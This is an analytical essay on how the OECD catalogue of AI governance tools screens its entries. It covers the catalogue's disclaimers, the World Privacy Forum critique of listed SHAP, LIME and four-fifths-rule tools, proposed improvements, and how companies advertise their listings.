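The four statements fit together best if the OECD screens submissions but does not test tools. The OECD states on the form and the overview page that it vets "submissions", but in the footer that it has not vetted the "tools and metrics" themselves. The Secretariat could therefore reject an irrelevant advertisement or ask for a missing link without running the software.

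This reading does not explain the promise to ensure accuracy. Checking accuracy is verification, which the OECD disclaims in its disclosures. The word "independently" still allows for limited checks that require no research, such as spotting a contradiction in a description or asking the submitter to confirm a claim. But most people would expect more from a review meant "to ensure accuracy". The OECD should either explain how the Secretariat checks facts or drop the phrase.

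The promise of objectivity is more believable, at least for recent entries. In mid-November 2026, 19 of the 20 descriptions on the OECD catalogue's front page opened with the tool's name, the word "is" and a plain statement of what kind of thing it is, compared with 11 of 20 in late August. Three of the November descriptions also contain disclaimers, for example that xsoft comply "does not certify compliance" and that a dataset on the EU's AI Act "is not legal advice". None of the August descriptions contains a similar disclaimer.

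Somebody at the OECD probably now edits the descriptions or gives submitters stricter instructions, since so many submitters are unlikely to have arrived at the same style by chance. Older entries can still read like advertisements. In December 2025 the OECD's entry for *Aequitas*, a toolkit that checks AI models for bias, called the toolkit "intuitive and easy to use". Editing for tone is useful, but it doesn't ensure that a description is true.

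### What the disclaimer covers

The footer and the OECD disclosures together cover five matters:

- Views: opinions in an entry belong to the contributor, not to the OECD or its partners.
- Errors: entries may contain mistakes and omissions, and the OECD does not guarantee that they are accurate or complete.
- Links: the OECD accepts no responsibility for problems that result from links to other people's tools, such as a download that damages a user's system.
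- Intellectual property: names, logos and other protected material still belong to their owners. A company that finds an open-source library in the catalogue gets its right to use the code from the library's licence, not from the listing.
- Endorsement: including a tool, metric or use case is not a recommendation by the OECD or its partners.

The disclosures supplement the OECD's general terms and conditions and do not replace them.

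This disclaimer fits some entries badly. The OECD describes the catalogue as "largely populated" with submissions from practitioners unaffiliated with the OECD or its partners. A lone developer in Qatar fits that description, but the OECD's British partners also supply standards and case studies in bulk. In the footer, the OECD also denies that its member countries endorse the entries. Read literally, that applies to Australia, a member country, and GovAI, the Australian government's own AI platform.

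ChatGPT adds category labels to the software that the OECD collects from GitHub. These labels are not third-party information, and neither the footer nor the disclosures make clear who is responsible if one is wrong.

### The World Privacy Forum's test

*Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon's December 2023 study for the World Privacy Forum, cited the OECD's promise to ensure accuracy and objectivity. Kaye and Dixon also searched the catalogue for three methods that researchers had criticised: SHAP, LIME and the US four-fifths rule.

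People mostly use SHAP and LIME to explain a single output of an AI model, such as one refused loan. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) adapts a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1951 for dividing credit for a result among the players in a game. In SHAP, the "players" are the pieces of information the model uses. For an estimate of house prices in a Californian neighbourhood, SHAP might give residents' income a value of +0.92 and the age of the houses −0.22, meaning that income raised the estimate and age lowered it. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) creates random variations on the case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results.

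Kaye and Dixon write that explanations from LIME and SHAP can mislead because both methods approximate a complicated model with a simpler one. LIME also relies on random variation, so it can give a different explanation for the same decision on a second run. In a survey that Kaye and Dixon cite, many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the SHAP values meant.

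The four-fifths rule comes from American hiring guidelines issued in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate, regulators generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the process disadvantages that group. LevelCheck's customer shortlisted 30% of men and 20% of women. The ratio is 20 / 30, or 67%, so the customer fails. If it had shortlisted 25% of women, the ratio would have been 83% and it would have passed, even if it had so many applicants that the gap was unlikely to be due to chance.

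The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. In June 2023 the head of the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law warned employers not to rely on the 80% threshold alone. Software developers have nevertheless built the threshold into general fairness tools, and Kaye and Dixon found it in guidance for Singapore's financial sector.

### Fifteen entries, and a separate 38%

Kaye and Dixon found nine catalogue entries that used SHAP, three that used LIME and three that used the four-fifths rule, 15 in total. They also mention "at least 12" entries, which matches the number for SHAP and LIME alone.

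Even the figure of 15 depends on how the tools are counted. InterpretML, a Microsoft toolkit, supports both SHAP and LIME, so the total is 15 only if InterpretML is counted once, under LIME. Kaye and Dixon's footnotes also cite two catalogue entries each for InterpretML and for AI Fairness 360, a toolkit that IBM created. Counting every entry separately gives 17. Such duplicates should be among the easiest problems for screening to catch.

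The study's best-known figure, 38%, is the share of governance tools that mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of the three methods. Kaye and Dixon examined 18 tools from governments and international organisations and found seven that did. They counted the whole catalogue as one of those seven, so the figure does not mean that 38% of its entries were faulty.

The study is good evidence that the OECD listed contested methods without testing them, but weaker evidence that the Secretariat reviewed submissions badly. All 15 entries could have passed both screening and verification if they were relevant, complete and accurately described. Some may also never have gone through the submission form. Four of the entries that Kaye and Dixon cite have the same date, 9 September 2022, which suggests a bulk import.

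Kaye and Dixon's criterion was also broad. Their objection to AI Fairness 360 concerns only one of its several methods for reducing bias. They acknowledge that researchers and practitioners disagree about how well SHAP, LIME and the four-fifths rule work. Much also depends on how they are used. An engineer might reasonably use SHAP to notice that a credit model relies heavily on postcodes, and then investigate. It would be riskier for a bank to present SHAP values to a rejected applicant as the definitive reason for its decision. The case for adding warnings to these entries is therefore much stronger than the case for removing them.

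Their review was not fully independent of the OECD either, since both belong to its network of AI experts and Dixon helped draft the OECD AI Principles.

### The OECD's reply and what followed

Andrews reports in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, an article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), that Perset, of the OECD Secretariat, agreed with the study's concerns but said the OECD could not vet every tool. If "vet" meant "test", her reply is consistent with the promise on the submission form. But Andrews was paraphrasing, so "vet" may not be Perset's word.

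Perset also said the OECD was working on a way for people to report possible problems with tools. Dixon told VentureBeat that the OECD was willing to cooperate and that AI governance tools in general could improve meaningfully within six months. Kaye went further in an interview with Hendrix (2024), published as *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, calling for better evaluation of such tools before publication, especially by influential organisations.

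Nearly three years later, the OECD does not appear to have added the reporting function. A tool's entry gives readers two options, "Modify this tool" and "Add use case", but has no visible button for reporting a fault. A critic could propose a change to the text or write to the OECD through its contact link.

The OECD has also not added warnings to two of the entries that Kaye and Dixon criticised. In December 2025 the Aequitas entry did not mention the four-fifths rule or its limits. In 2026 the OECD's metric entry for SHAP still described SHAP as "a theoretically sound approach" and showed 18,717 citations.

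The SHAP entry also appears to contain a factual error. It lists the method's desirable properties as "local accuracy, consistency, and feature independence". In the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee name local accuracy, consistency and missingness, which means that a feature absent from the case gets no credit. Feature independence is an assumption they use to make the values easier to calculate, and it often fails in practice because features such as income and house size tend to rise together. The mistake is a failure of verification, since anyone who compared the entry with the paper could have caught it.

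Readers who look further can find some criticism of SHAP in the shortcomings section of the OECD's *Nvidia* (2023) use case, which is about explaining credit decisions. *Nvidia* (2023) warns that SHAP needs a lot of computing power, that its results can be very sensitive to the input data, and that data scientists can calculate SHAP values only approximately. It also presents graphics processors as the answer to the first problem. Nvidia sells these processors, which may be why the use case covers computing power more thoroughly than reliability.

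### Would more fields help?

The table compares the main fields that Kaye and Dixon proposed adding to the 2021 framework with what the OECD asks for now.

| Proposed field | Closest match on the current forms | Who could fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Validity and reliability | No field for tools; the use-case form asks how a tool compares with others | Independent testers |
| User reviews and ratings | Use cases, but no ratings | Users |
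| Cost of using and testing the tool | Usage rights, such as "fee-based", but no price | Developer or seller |
| Data policy | None | Developer or seller |
| Funding, commercial interests and affiliations | The submitter's relation to the tool | Developer and submitter |

The OECD could easily add fields for conflicts of interest and data policy. A company can declare in one line that it sells the product. A link to a data policy would help LevelCheck's customers, who upload records about job applicants and need to know whether the company keeps those records or trains its own models on them. These fields would be harder to fill in for entries that the developer did not submit. An academic who recommends a company's product may not know who funded it, and nobody fills in a form for software that the OECD imports from GitHub. The OECD would have to accept some blank fields or exclude useful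 tools.

User reviews also take little effort to collect, but they are easy to manipulate. A seller's employees could praise its product and criticise a competitor's, so the Secretariat would need to moderate the reviews. Specialised tools might get only one or two reviews. The OECD already invites users to submit detailed use cases, but even a popular toolkit like Aequitas had none in December 2025.

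Checking validity would be the most valuable addition, and it would take by far the most work. One person spending a single working day on each of the 938 tools that Papademas and colleagues counted would need more than four years. A day would not be enough to test a bias detector on hiring, lending and medical data, and developers would release new versions in the meantime. Testing would also make the disclaimer harder to defend, because readers would reasonably assume that the OECD recommends the tools that pass its tests.

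Kaye and Dixon would go further and require robust documentation before publication for every tool, however simple. Large companies could easily comply, but the volunteers behind a small open-source project might not bother. The catalogue would probably become more reliable but smaller, with a larger share of commercial tools.

A better compromise would be for the OECD to ask submitters for a link to any independent evaluation, and to print "none supplied" where there isn't one. The OECD would not have to judge the evaluation, and readers could see which tools had one. The OECD could also ask submitters when people should not use the tool. For a tool built on the four-fifths rule, the answer might be "outside US hiring, or as the only test". Some developers already volunteer this kind of information. For example, one fairness checklist in the catalogue includes a warning that completing it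 "will not guarantee fairness".

### How companies advertise their listings

Companies have an incentive to make a listing sound like approval. Holistic AI announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its products, and in the same announcement called them "the approved tools". "Accepted" is fair, since the OECD reviews submissions and can presumably turn them down, but "approved" suggests that the OECD judged the products to be good, which it says it does not do.

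Holistic AI (2024) used more careful wording in a March 2024 press release, saying that the catalogue "included" its products. But the company also called the catalogue a "one-stop shop for robust solutions", which again implies that somebody had checked their quality.

ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage information technology, announced that its framework for digital trust had been added to the OECD Catalogue soon after it was added to the UK's Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques. ISACA said that being on both lists "underscores ISACA's leadership" in responsible technology governance. But the British government, like the OECD, says that inclusion in its list is not an endorsement, as Kaye and Dixon note.

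BABL AI, which audits AI systems, is a recent example. In a February 2026 update to the company's announcement, *BABL AI Added to OECD.AI Database*, Werner (2024) wrote that visibility on platforms like OECD.AI mattered more as organisations looked for "trusted, third-party AI assurance providers". Werner also described OECD.AI as a resource for people seeking "credible governance tools". BABL AI did not claim that the OECD had approved its work, but a potential customer could easily draw that conclusion.

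The OECD's disclaimer does little to prevent this, because it appears on the OECD's own pages, not in company announcements. The disclosures set no rules for how companies may describe a listing. The submission form makes the problem worse, since a company can truthfully tell customers that the OECD promised to vet its product's entry before publication.

The OECD already publishes a clearer notice for another organisation. One entry from November 2026 is an unofficial checklist based on a list of security risks from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. Its description ends with "OWASP has not endorsed the tool." The OECD could put the same sentence, with its own name, in every description and ask companies to repeat it when they advertise a listing.
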